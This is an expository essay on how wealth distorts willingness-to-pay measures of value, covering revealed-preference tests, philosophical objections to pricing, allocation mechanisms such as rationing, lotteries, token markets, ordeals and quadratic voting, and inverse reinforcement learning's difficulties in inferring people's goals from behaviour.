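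Banzhaf calculated limits of this kind from all the choices, without assuming a particular formula for utility. Where a person's choices broke GARP, he added the smallest errors that would make them consistent, much like the cuts to a buyer's budget in Afriat's efficiency index. The average household's annualised willingness to pay for one package of improvements was between $44 and $210. A standard statistical model, which makes stronger assumptions, gave $49, near the bottom of that range.

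About 97 per cent of the observations could be explained without assuming any error. This is encouraging, but people have little chance to contradict themselves when they make only a few choices between options that differ in several ways.

The method also doesn't remove the effect of wealth. In the simplest version of the model, a person's utility is

α(y − p) + βx,

where y is income, p is the cost of the programme and x is the improvement. The marginal utility of money is α, and β is the utility of one unit of improvement. The most she would pay for one unit is β/α, so a lower α still raises her answer.

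### Things people refuse to price

In 1980, the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, land sacred to them that the government had seized in 1877. The Sioux tribes refused the money and asked for the land back, although many of their members are poor. With interest, the unclaimed award has grown to more than $1 billion. If surveyors had asked the Sioux to name a price, they would have received protest answers, and an analyst who dropped those answers would have excluded the people who cared most about the land.

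The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose someone can't rank a career in law against one in music. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make her prefer law. If she still can't rank them after the raise, they were not equal. A record of choices can't reveal this, because it shows only the job she took.

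Raz also thought that refusing certain exchanges is part of what some relationships are. A person who would give up a friend for the right sum has misunderstood what friendship is, rather than put a very high price on it.

Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argued that people value things in different ways, including use, respect, love and awe. In her view, willingness to pay measures how people value goods for their private use, but not what they would defend as citizens after discussion with others.

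Michael Sandel objects to some markets because inequality can make a sale unfair, and to others because a price can corrupt the thing sold. One of his examples is a Swiss village that the government was considering as a site for nuclear waste. In a 1993 survey by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, 51 per cent of residents said they would accept the site. Support fell to 25 per cent when the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation. The offer seems to have turned a civic duty into a sale, so asking for a price can change the preference a researcher is trying to measure.

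Debra Satz judges markets by whether the people in them are poorly informed, whether some are desperate, and whether the trade causes extreme harm to individuals or to society. Her account explains why some prices people accept are poor evidence of what they want. If someone sells a kidney for 1,000 to pay a debt, the price may reflect how badly she needs money far more than how much she values her health.

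Economists can reply that public budgets force these trade-offs anyway. A council that spends 2 million to route a road around a burial ground has 2 million less for clinics. If it would have refused to spend 5 million, it implicitly values the burial ground at between 2 and 5 million. The council still makes this choice if it leaves the value unstated, and people may then not notice that it protects one group's graves but not another's.

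The reply shows that officials need to know what protection costs and should be able to explain why they treat similar cases differently, but not that residents' willingness to pay is the right measure of what the road would destroy. The council could choose the longer route out of respect for the dead without believing that some sum would have made up for digging up their graves.

### Evidence that is not in money

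Researchers can instead observe how much time people spend on something. Time is more equally distributed than wealth because everyone has 24 hours in a day, and the walks to Kenyan springs looked like a much larger sacrifice when measured in days than in dollars. But free time is unequal too. A lawyer can pay someone to clean her house, while a cleaner with two jobs may have no time to visit a park she would love. Time spent can also reflect a lack of alternatives, as when a family walks for water because it has no tap.

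Wellbeing surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Since 2021, British Treasury guidance has let officials value a one-point rise for one person for one year at about £13,000, whatever that person's income, so a rich person's satisfaction doesn't count for more. The method still assumes that people use the scale in the same way, and it misses hardship that people have grown used to, as well as anyone too young to answer.

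Capability measures record what people are able to do or be. One British questionnaire for adults, ICECAP-A, covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. The weights for the answers come from a survey in which members of the public picked the best and worst features of various lives, without saying what they would pay for them. Like Nussbaum's list, ICECAP-A can detect deprivation in someone who says she is content. However, it applies the same weights to everyone, so it can't show that one person would gladly give up some stability for more autonomy.

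Researchers can also ask people to trade one benefit directly for another, as in the survey that compared years of life with years in poverty. In Banzhaf's simplest model, a person's willingness to pay is β₁/α for restoring a stream and β₂/α for restoring an acre of forest, where α is the marginal utility of money. Dividing the first by the second cancels α and leaves β₁/β₂, the number of acres she would give up for a stream. Such questions may also suit respondents better, since Arrow and colleagues reported that market researchers estimate relative demand better than absolute demand.

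Wealth can still affect the ratio indirectly, for example if only richer people can afford to fish in the streams. The ratio also doesn't measure how strongly a person cares. Someone who would be heartbroken to lose either the streams or the forest can have the same ratio as someone who would barely notice.

Arrow and colleagues suggested research that would ask people to state their willingness to pay in familiar goods, such as the clothes or small appliances they would give up. That might make the sacrifice easier to imagine, but giving up a coat is harder for someone who owns only one.

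## Allocating goods without letting wealth decide

Instead of selling a scarce good to the highest bidder, officials can give everyone an equal share, hold a lottery, issue tokens that buy nothing else, or make people queue. These methods reduce the advantage of wealth, but some of them also give the good to people who hardly want it, whom a price would have deterred.

### Prices or equal rations

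Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, assumed that a person buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

units of a good at price p. A and B are constants, λ is the person's marginal utility of money, which averages 1, and ε is the person's need, which averages 0 and is unrelated to income. Weitzman measured need by how much someone buys compared with others on the same income. The ideal share is therefore what each person would buy if everyone had the same income.

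Suppose there are 6 kilos of rice per person, A is 10 and B is 1. Money matters three times as much to poor people (λ = 1.5) as to rich people (λ = 0.5). Half of each group needs 3 kilos more than average and the other half needs 3 kilos less. The market clears at a price of 4.

| | Ideal share | Bought at a price of 4 | Equal ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Rich, low need | 3 | 5 | 6 |
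| Poor, high need | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Poor, low need | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The market leaves each person 2 kilos away from their ideal share and rationing leaves them 3 kilos away, so the market does better. If each person's needs were only 1 kilo above or below average, rationing would do better, because it would be off by 1 kilo and the market would still be off by 2.

Weitzman compared the average squared errors, which are V(ε) for rations and B²p²V(λ) for the market, where V is the variance. Prices therefore do better when needs vary widely and incomes don't, and rations do better in the reverse case. An analyst can tell which does better without measuring utility, because prices do better if the variance of purchases among people with the same income is more than half the variance among everyone. In the table, the two variances are 9 and 13, so prices do better. With the smaller differences in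 need, they are 1 and 5, so rations do better.

The formula also implies that shortages strengthen the case for rationing. Suppose each person's need is only 1 kilo above or below average and the supply of rice falls to 4 kilos per person. The price rises to 6 and the market's error grows from 2 kilos to 3, while the error from rationing stays at 1. *Price gouging* (2025) makes a related argument about emergencies, when a sharp rise in the price of something like sandbags can strain poor buyers and bring windfalls to sellers who need the money less.

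Weitzman's comparison leaves out the money that buyers pay, and he warned that what happens to it "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". In the medicine auction, a coin toss would give the poor buyer an average gain of 0.1. If the rich buyer instead won the dose for 1,813 and the auctioneer gave that money to the poor buyer, the poor buyer would gain 0.17.

### Using low bids as evidence

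An official often can't identify the people to whom money matters most. If she offered better terms to anyone who expected hard times, everyone would claim to expect them. But she can find out what people are willing to pay, and *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) examines how to use this as evidence of how much money matters to them. When nearly everyone needs a good, such as housing, someone who bids low is more likely to be short of money than uninterested.

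Suppose the most that applicants for council flats would pay is spread evenly between 0 and 100 a week, and there are flats for 80 per cent of them. A price of 20 clears the market. The council keeps this price but adds a free lottery in which half the entrants win a flat. Someone willing to pay r gains r − 20 by renting and r/2 on average by entering the lottery. Applicants who would pay more than 40 therefore rent, and the others enter the lottery. Sixty per cent of applicants rent and another 20 per cent win, so the council still fills every flat.

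Someone who would pay 20 gains nothing from the ordinary market but 10 on average from the lottery. But the council collects less rent with the lottery. If it shares the money equally among all applicants, each gets 12 instead of 16. After allowing for this, only applicants who would pay between 8 and 32 come out ahead. Those who would pay less than 8 lose, and they may be the poorest.

The lottery is worth an average of 2 per applicant, and the lost rent costs 4 per applicant. Since all the benefit goes to entrants, the lottery is worthwhile only if money matters more than twice as much to them as to the average applicant.

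*Inequality and Market Design* (Dworczak, 2024) derives the same threshold more generally, assuming evenly spread bids and equally shared revenue. A single price is best if people at every level of willingness to pay have an expected welfare weight of no more than twice the average. If the weight at some level is higher, the best rule may offer a choice between a high price that guarantees the good and a low price with rationing, depending on the cost of supply. For example, if the council could build fewer flats, it might help poor applicants more by charging a higher rent and sharing out the extra money.

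Even when a good has a single price, Dworczak's formula sets it above cost if the buyers are richer than average, and returns the profit to everyone. When buyers and sellers differ in wealth, Dworczak and his co-authors recommend a tax-like gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive, with the proceeds going to the poorer side. An earlier version of their paper, *Redistribution through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour 2018), gives the example of Iran, which has the only legal market for kidneys. Its government sets a minimum price partly to help donors, who tend to be poor.

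These results assume that the official can pay people cash. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, consider an official who can identify a poor group but can't pay cash only to its members. If everyone in the group wants the good, the official should give the lowest-quality version free to those willing to pay least and charge the others reduced prices for better versions. If she can pay the group cash, giving the good free to all its members is never the best policy.

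Akbarpour and colleagues also conclude that market prices are best in many settings, perhaps most. When a government sells public resources to companies, the revenue is usually worth more to society than a discount for the buyers. For cheap everyday goods, bids depend mostly on taste, so they are weak evidence of who is poor. Even for housing, a low bid is evidence of poverty only on average. A poor family desperate for a flat may bid more than a richer one that already has a home, and the official would treat the poor family as the richer one.

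### Charging richer buyers more

A seller who knows something about its customers can charge different groups different prices. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto, 2026) studies how a regulator should divide customers into groups when a monopolist will then choose the most profitable price for each group.

Suppose 12 people would pay 1 for a product, 12 would pay 2 and 12 would pay 3, and the product costs nothing to make. A seller who must set a single price charges 2 and earns 48. A regulator who wants the largest total consumer surplus can group everyone who would pay 1 with 4 people who would pay 2 and 8 who would pay 3. The seller can do no better than charge this group 1, and charges everyone else 2. A regulator who favours people who would pay less instead puts everyone who would pay 1 or 2 in one group, where the price is 1, and the others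 pay 3.

| | Seller's profit | Surplus of those who would pay 2 | Surplus of those who would pay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single price | 48 | 0 | 12 |
| Largest total surplus | 48 | 4 | 20 |
| Favouring low bidders | 60 | 12 | 0 |

People who would pay 1 get the product under either division, but they get no surplus. But favouring low bidders also separates high bidders so well that the seller can charge them the most they would pay. Augias and colleagues show that this extra profit is sometimes unavoidable.

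They also cite a field experiment by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, in which personalised prices reduced total consumer surplus but could still raise welfare on measures that give more weight to people with low willingness to pay. As with the flats, this helps the poor only if the people with low willingness to pay are mostly people with little money.

### Equal budgets of tokens

Another approach is to give everyone the same number of tokens, which they can spend only on the goods on offer. Suppose each of the two medicine buyers splits 100 tokens between bids for the dose and a concert ticket, in proportion to what they would gain from each.

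| | Gain from medicine | Gain from concert | Tokens for medicine | Tokens for concert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor buyer | 0.2 | 0.05 | 80 | 20 |
| Rich buyer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50 | 50 |
| Rich buyer, with gains ten times as large | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

The poor buyer wins the medicine and the rich buyer wins the concert ticket. But if the rich buyer's gains were ten times as large, he would still bid 50 for each, because the multiplication cancels out:

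100 × (10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.05) = 50.

The dose would now do him two and a half times as much good as it would do her, yet their bids would be the same. Tokens show how much each person wants the medicine compared with the concert, but not whether one person wants it more than another. The same limit affects machine-learning models trained on many people's pooled comparisons.

The bids also depend on what else is on offer. If the poor buyer could also bid for a rent voucher that would give her 0.75, her proportional bid for the medicine would fall from 80 to 20. If the rich buyer had no use for the voucher, his bid would stay at 50 and he would win the medicine. Someone with many urgent needs has to divide her tokens among more goods, so poverty can still lower a bid even when budgets are equal.

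*Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) studies a simpler choice between a fixed amount of one good and a fixed amount of another. People choose based on the ratio of the two goods' values to them, so their choices also don't show how much they need either good. A menu that offers a small amount of either good or a larger bundle of both is sometimes better. People with a specialised need can then take the good they want, and people who could use both can take the bundle.

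Bidders may also have reasons not to bid in proportion to their gains. If the poor buyer expects her rival to bid 50 tokens for the medicine, she can win it with 51 and bid the other 49 on the concert. An observer would wrongly conclude that she wanted the two about equally. If the medicine were the only thing on offer, both buyers would bid all 100 tokens, however little they wanted it.

An organiser can reduce such tactics by asking people for their preferences and having a computer do the buying. The computer looks for token prices at which demand roughly matches supply, then gives each person the best bundle their budget can buy. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists this method, called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, among the main results for assigning bundles of goods. In a large market, one person's answers hardly affect the prices, so people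 have little to gain by misreporting.

### A token market for food banks

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered each truckload to the food bank at the head of a queue. It tried to give every area the same amount of food per poor person, but it knew little about what food banks already had, so it could offer potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank when the warehouse there was full of them.

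Prendergast helped design the system that replaced the queue, and describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Food banks bid for truckloads in sealed auctions twice a day, using a currency called shares. The charity decided against real money because food banks in richer areas could raise more of it. Each food bank's budget of shares depends on how many poor people live in its area, and every night the charity redistributes the shares spent that day by the same formula. Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest or bid jointly for a truckload. Bids can go as low as minus 2,000 shares, so a food bank can receive shares for collecting a load nobody wants.

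The bids revealed preferences that the charity hadn't known about. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, mainly because food banks already had plenty of produce from local donors. Food banks that bought mostly cheaper food received 66 per cent more of it than under the queue, and 10 per cent more of the expensive kinds. They could get this extra food partly because better-supplied food banks left more of their shares unspent.

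*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022) estimated that reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used a different model and bids from 2014 to 2017. He estimated that the improvement over the queue was equivalent to 32.7 per cent more food, and that 87.9 per cent of food banks were better off.

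Altmann attributes 48 per cent of the improvement to offering many loads at once, so that food banks can see what else is available before they choose, and 36 per cent to letting them show how strongly they want each load. Charities might therefore get much of the benefit by offering several loads together, without running an auction.

The shares can't show whether people in Idaho need a truckload more than people in Los Angeles do. Feeding America made that judgement when it tied budgets to poverty. The system suits food banks unusually well, because more than a million pounds of food arrive every day and a food bank that loses a bid can save its shares for the next day. A patient who needs the only dose today can't wait. Food banks were still using the system in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

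### Making people wait or travel

Officials can also require people to give up time for a benefit. Suppose people must wait an hour to receive a payment of 10. Someone who earns 20 an hour won't bother, but someone who earns 2 an hour will. Economists call such a requirement an ordeal.

If two people work the same hours, an hour's pay is the same share of each person's income. Under logarithmic utility, losing that pay therefore reduces their utility equally, even though the poorer person loses less money. If η is above 1, the poorer person loses more utility. The working paper *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues) therefore treats the effect of an ordeal on who applies as an open question, and reports an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages to test it.

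The experiment compared two ways of enrolling poor families in a government cash payment programme. In some villages, officials followed the usual procedure of visiting households and automatically enrolling those that passed a test based on their assets. In others, people had to go and apply before facing the same test. The blog Roving Bandit (2012), summarising the working paper, reports that recipients who had to apply consumed 13 per cent less per person than recipients under the usual procedure. The very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the money when people had to apply.

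This is good evidence for placing a small burden on applicants, but not for long queues. The published version of *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that making it slightly harder still to apply did not improve targeting. Better-off families may also have stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the asset test, so the same burden might deter fewer of them without the test.

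An ordeal that makes 1,000 people each wait an hour wastes 1,000 hours, whereas a fee would at least have raised money for the programme. Waiting is also much harder for some poor people than for others. A mother with a sick child or a man who can't walk to the office may need the payment more than anyone in the queue.

### Quadratic voting

People can buy votes instead of goods when the decision is shared, such as whether to build a clinic. Under quadratic voting, which Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl developed, v votes cost v², so two votes cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs about 2v, so a person who buys votes until the next one isn't worth its price ends up with a number proportional to how much a vote is worth to them. If the price per vote were constant, someone who valued a vote at slightly more than that price would buy as many as possible.

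When people pay for votes with money, how much a vote is worth to them depends on their wealth. Suppose the clinic would raise the poor buyer's utility by 0.2 units and lower the rich buyer's by 0.05. Dividing by each person's marginal utility of money gives monetary stakes of roughly 2,000 for her and 5,000 for him. He would therefore cast about two and a half times as many votes against the clinic as she would for it, although she has four times as much utility at stake. Sharing the proceeds equally among voters would give her some money back but wouldn't change this ratio.

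Organisers can avoid this by giving everyone equal credits to spend across several issues. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used such a system to decide which spending bills to prioritise. If a person has 100 credits and a vote is equally likely to be decisive on every issue, the best number of votes on issue i is

vᵢ = 10gᵢ / √(g₁² + g₂² + …),

where gᵢ is what the person would gain from winning that issue. With gains of 0.2 and 0.05 from two issues, the poor buyer would cast about 9.7 and 2.4 votes. With gains of 0.05 from each, the rich buyer would cast 7.1 on both. Multiplying all of one person's gains by ten changes nothing, so credits have the same limit as tokens. They reveal which issues matter most to a voter, but not whether one voter has more at stake than another.

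People can also get around the rising price by splitting their votes. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten people casting one vote each pay only 10 in total. Someone can therefore gain influence for fewer credits by registering under false names or paying friends to vote, and a richer person can pay more friends.

### Resale

If people can resell what they receive, wealth may still decide who ends up with it. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets the dose. If the poor buyer wins, she would accept 2,214 for it and her rival would pay up to 4,877, so he ends up with the dose either way. Weitzman similarly argues that letting people sell ration tickets makes both buyer and seller better off by their own standards, but doesn't necessarily bring more of the good to those who need it most.

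Whether to allow resale therefore depends on the scheme's purpose. Officials should let a poor person sell if they want to make her better off in her own judgement, but they may have to forbid resale if they want the medicine to reach the patient it would help most.

Resale also makes people's choices harder to interpret. Someone bidding with tokens who can sell what she wins will bid for whatever fetches the most money, even if she has no use for it. Feeding America partly guards against this by not letting food banks exchange shares for money. In the council flats example, an applicant who would pay 80 could enter the free lottery and rent from one of the winners if she lost. Richer applicants would then join the lottery, so entering it would no longer be evidence that someone was poor.

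## Learning one person's goals from behaviour by machine

An engineer who wants a robot to clean a table would struggle to write a formula for a well-cleaned one. The engineer can instead record people cleaning tables and have a program find a reward function, a numerical score for each action, that their behaviour would maximise. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, hoping to use it to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that perform tasks well.

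The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward, and the program searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the program observes the policy and searches for the reward.

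Suppose a woman can stay at home or walk to a shop. At the shop, she can buy bread and go home, or go home without it. Buying bread gives her a reward of 10, and everything else gives her 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, her best policy is to walk to the shop and buy bread every time. An observer who sees her do this has to work out that she wants the bread.

### The softmax rule

Nobody follows the best policy every time, so many IRL programs assume only that people choose better actions more often. Under the softmax rule, a person in state s takes action a with probability

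exp(βQ(s, a)) / (exp(βQ(s, a₁)) + exp(βQ(s, a₂)) + …),

where the sum covers every action she could take. Q(s, a) is roughly the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes action a now and keeps following the same rule. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If tea scores 1 more than coffee, she chooses tea half the time when β is 0, 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and over 99 per cent of the time when β is 5.

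Economists arrived at the same formula separately. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with a method that Rust developed in the 1980s by extending Daniel McFadden's models of single choices to choices over time. The economic method assumes that a person always takes her best option but knows things the observer doesn't, such as that she has a headache. These things raise or lower the value of each option by a random amount. If the amounts follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, her choices will appear to the observer to follow softmax probabilities.

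In machine learning, researchers often derive the formula by adding to the reward a bonus for varying one's actions. Both models predict the same choices, so researchers can't tell from a record of choices whether a person is erratic or is responding sensibly to something nobody recorded.

Economists use such models to predict the effects of untried policies. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), for example, estimated what Danish car buyers want, then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher petrol tax would make most Danes better off. Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published use of IRL.

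Unlike Afriat's test, a softmax model can't rule out that someone has stable goals. It gives every action some probability, so an analyst can always attribute a contradiction to noise.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even a complete record of someone's policy fits many reward functions. If every action in every state had the same reward, every policy would be optimal, so this reward function could explain anything a perfect optimiser did. The softmax rule excludes it for most people, because people with equal rewards for every action would choose at random, and most don't. But adding 5 to every reward still leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing β by 10.

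The least obvious gap comes from shaping terms, which move reward from one step to another. An analyst gives each state s a number h(s), then adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for an action that leads from s to s′. The person later loses, on leaving a state, what she gained on entering it, so her best policy stays the same. In the bread example, if h is 10 at the shop and 0 at home, the shaping term adds 10γ to the reward for going from home to the shop and subtracts 10 from the reward for going back.

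| Action | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the shop | 0 | 9 |
| Buy bread and go home | 10 | 0 |
| Go home without bread | 0 | −10 |

The second reward describes a woman who enjoys the walk, gets nothing from the bread, and hates leaving a shop empty-handed, but who behaves exactly like the woman who wants bread.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much freedom this leaves under the softmax rule. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function contains nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The analyst can therefore choose n numbers freely, which is two of the four here.

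The choice matters when circumstances change. Suppose a road closure sends the woman back home every time she sets off. If she wants bread, she no longer has a reason to leave the house. A program that had learned the second reward would still credit her with 9 for every attempt and predict that she keeps trying.

Watching her during the closure would therefore expose the mistake. Cao and colleagues prove that observing someone in two environments is enough to determine the reward, up to an added constant, if the environments differ sufficiently in where actions lead or in how heavily people discount the future. The road closure meets this condition. Economists need something similar, since purchases can contradict each other only if budgets cross. The proof assumes that the observer knows β, the discount factors and the effects of every action. If the two environments are too alike, small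 errors in the observed choices can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, are more pessimistic about moving to a new environment. If the reward can depend on where an action leads, an analyst who observes a policy in one environment can infer almost nothing about the reward for any action whose consequences change in a new one. But if a machine will work only in the environment where it learned, most of this uncertainty about the reward is harmless, because the rewards that fit the data usually lead to the same best policy.

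Fu and colleagues (2018) showed the problem with a simulated four-legged ant. When they disabled two of its legs, a method that tied the reward to the original conditions failed completely, but one that separated out the shaping terms let the ant learn a new way to crawl.

Researchers with only one environment can instead assume a value for the reward from one action in each state. Peter Lee and colleagues (2026), who study readers of serialised fiction, assume that a reader who stops gets 0 from then on. An analyst who assumes that staying at home and leaving the shop empty-handed are both worth 0 will recover the reward of 10 for bread. If leaving empty-handed upsets the woman, this estimate will be wrong even though it fits everything she does.

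Noise in people's choices can show how large the differences in reward are. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, we learn only that she prefers tea. If she chooses tea 73 per cent of the time and follows the softmax rule, the difference in reward is 1/β, and at 88 per cent it is 2/β. Skalse and colleagues note that this works only if the noise has the right form. The differences are also measured relative to each person's own noise, so a careful chooser will seem to care more about everything than a distracted one. The method is therefore a poor way to compare the rich buyer of the medicine with the poor one.

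### Goals or mistakes

These results assume that the observer knows how a person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy, p(R). The planner contains her biases and mistakes as well as her skill. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone rules out no goal at all. At least three odd explanations fit the woman who buys bread:

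- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- At each moment, she wants to do exactly what she does.
- At each moment, she wants to avoid what she does, and always picks the action she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't help to rule out such explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three odd explanations need hardly anything more, so they are among the simplest. A more reasonable explanation, in which the woman has certain wants but is forgetful or impatient in particular ways, takes longer to describe. An analyst can also reverse it, with hardly any increase in length, by supposing that she wants the opposite and plans so badly that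 she always gets the opposite of what she wants.

The argument is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to reasonable languages, a class nobody has defined precisely.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts the problem with physics, where scientists can use either of two theories that make identical predictions. The choice between explanations of a person's goals matters as soon as a machine acts on them. Two explanations could fit the woman's behaviour equally well, but one could lead a robot to bring her bread and the other to hide it from her.

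Observing her in more environments solved the problem with shaping terms, but it doesn't solve this one. Observers have to assume something about how people reason. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

One approach is to study people whose goals are fairly obvious. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving, which let them work out what the players believed about different serves. They concluded that poor choices of serve came from mistaken beliefs. This approach doesn't carry over directly to the medicine, because there the observer is trying to find out what each buyer would gain.

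### Options the person never had

A program with an accurate model of how someone plans can still be wrong about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

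The researchers classify such errors by how the options the robot assumes differ from the real ones, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in either set. They leave out cases where the person does something the robot had assumed was impossible, because the robot could then detect its mistake.

They tested each kind of error in four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her, and the robot inferred how much she minded lava and long routes, then planned its own route. Its regret was the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so a negative figure means the error helped. The table gives the average over 24 trials for each kind of error.

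| Could the person choose the best option? | How the robot's assumed options differ | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some real options missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Extra options added | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, others added | −0.001 |
| No | Extra options added | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, others added | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 for every kind of error, so the high average in the last row comes from a few very bad trials, one with a regret of 24.7. In the worst cases, every option the robot assumed the person had was at least as good as the one she took. For example, if both routes open to her cross a lot of lava, she takes the slightly better one. If the robot assumes she could have taken shorter routes with less lava, it infers that she prefers more lava and longer routes.

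The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed options turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that these errors cancel out on average if, in each pair of sets, either set is equally likely to be the real one and the other the assumed one, and the person would make the same choice from both.

In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she missed a route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed she had considered this route and rejected it, and its regret was 0.67. Small blind spots like this are probably common in real life.

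Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming people have too many options. This is reasonable if people lack options at random, as in most of their experiments. But poverty tends to remove the options a person would like best, which makes the error more like the one in the fourth row. Assuming too many options is also hard to detect as a mistake. An observer who underestimates a buyer's budget will eventually see her buy something he thought she couldn't afford. If he overestimates it, he will see only refusals, which he can always explain by a lack of interest.

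### A program that cannot see wealth

Suppose a pharmacy charges 2,000 for the medicine and a patient has 1,000, so she has to go without. A program with no data on her wealth assumes that she has 55,000 and chose not to buy. It starts by treating a gain of 0.5 and a gain of 0 as equally likely, with β at 10. Under logarithmic utility, it calculates that someone who would gain 0.5 would decline 1 per cent of the time, and someone who would gain nothing would decline 59 per cent. After one refusal, it therefore puts the chance that she would gain 0.5 at under 2 per cent. If it had used her real options, it would have left the chance at 50 per cent, because she would have gone without whatever her gain.

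The poor buyer in the auction example has 10,000, so she could pay 2,000 for the dose, but the program can still get her options wrong. She is choosing between the dose with 8,000 left over and no dose with 10,000. If the program assumes she has 55,000, it models her choice as one between the dose with 53,000 left over and no dose with 55,000. Its only data is that she declined, which fits either description.

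The poor buyer would gain 0.2 units of utility from the dose and the rich buyer 0.05, so at 2,000 she declines and he buys. Suppose the program assumes that both have 55,000 and that neither makes mistakes. It calculates that paying 2,000 would lower either buyer's utility by ln(55,000/53,000), or 0.037. It therefore infers that her gain is below 0.037 and his is above it, so that she wants the medicine less, when she would actually gain four times as much as he would. Observing the same choices again would only strengthen this wrong inference.

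Now suppose the program knows each buyer's wealth and knows that both have logarithmic utility. Paying 2,000 would lower the poor buyer's utility by ln(10,000/8,000), or 0.223, so her gain must be below 0.223. It would lower the rich buyer's by ln(100,000/98,000), or 0.020, so his gain must be above 0.020. The true gains of 0.2 and 0.05 fit these limits, but so would gains of 0.01 for her and 0.5 for him. The program no longer draws the wrong conclusion, but it can't tell which buyer would gain more.

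### Asking questions and changing the situation

A program that interacts with people can collect evidence that a record of past sales doesn't contain. For example, it can offer the medicine at other prices. Suppose the poor buyer accepts at 1,000 and the rich buyer refuses at 6,000. Under logarithmic utility, her gain must be above 0.105 and his below 0.062, so she would gain more. Under square-root utility, the same answers don't show who would gain more, because paying 6,000 would reduce his utility almost twice as much as paying 1,000 would reduce hers.

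An engineer can also make wealth part of the state, so the same reward function predicts different choices as a person becomes richer. A windfall then acts as a second environment. With 10,000, the poor buyer bids 1,813. If she inherits 90,000 and her need for the medicine stays the same, she bids 18,127 under logarithmic utility but about 5,930 under square-root utility. Her new bid is therefore evidence of how fast her marginal utility of money falls, much as the loans in Nairobi showed how far a shortage of cash had lowered bids for stoves. An analyst still has to assume her utility and the rich buyer's are on the same scale.

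The program could also ask the shopper. Freedman and colleagues suggest that when a person's choice looks unrealistic, a robot could check with her whether its assumptions about her options are right. The shopper could quickly explain that she hadn't seen the other peanuts. Questions about money are harder, because people may not want to answer, and may claim to be short of cash if that gets them a lower price.

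### Whether preferences are the right target

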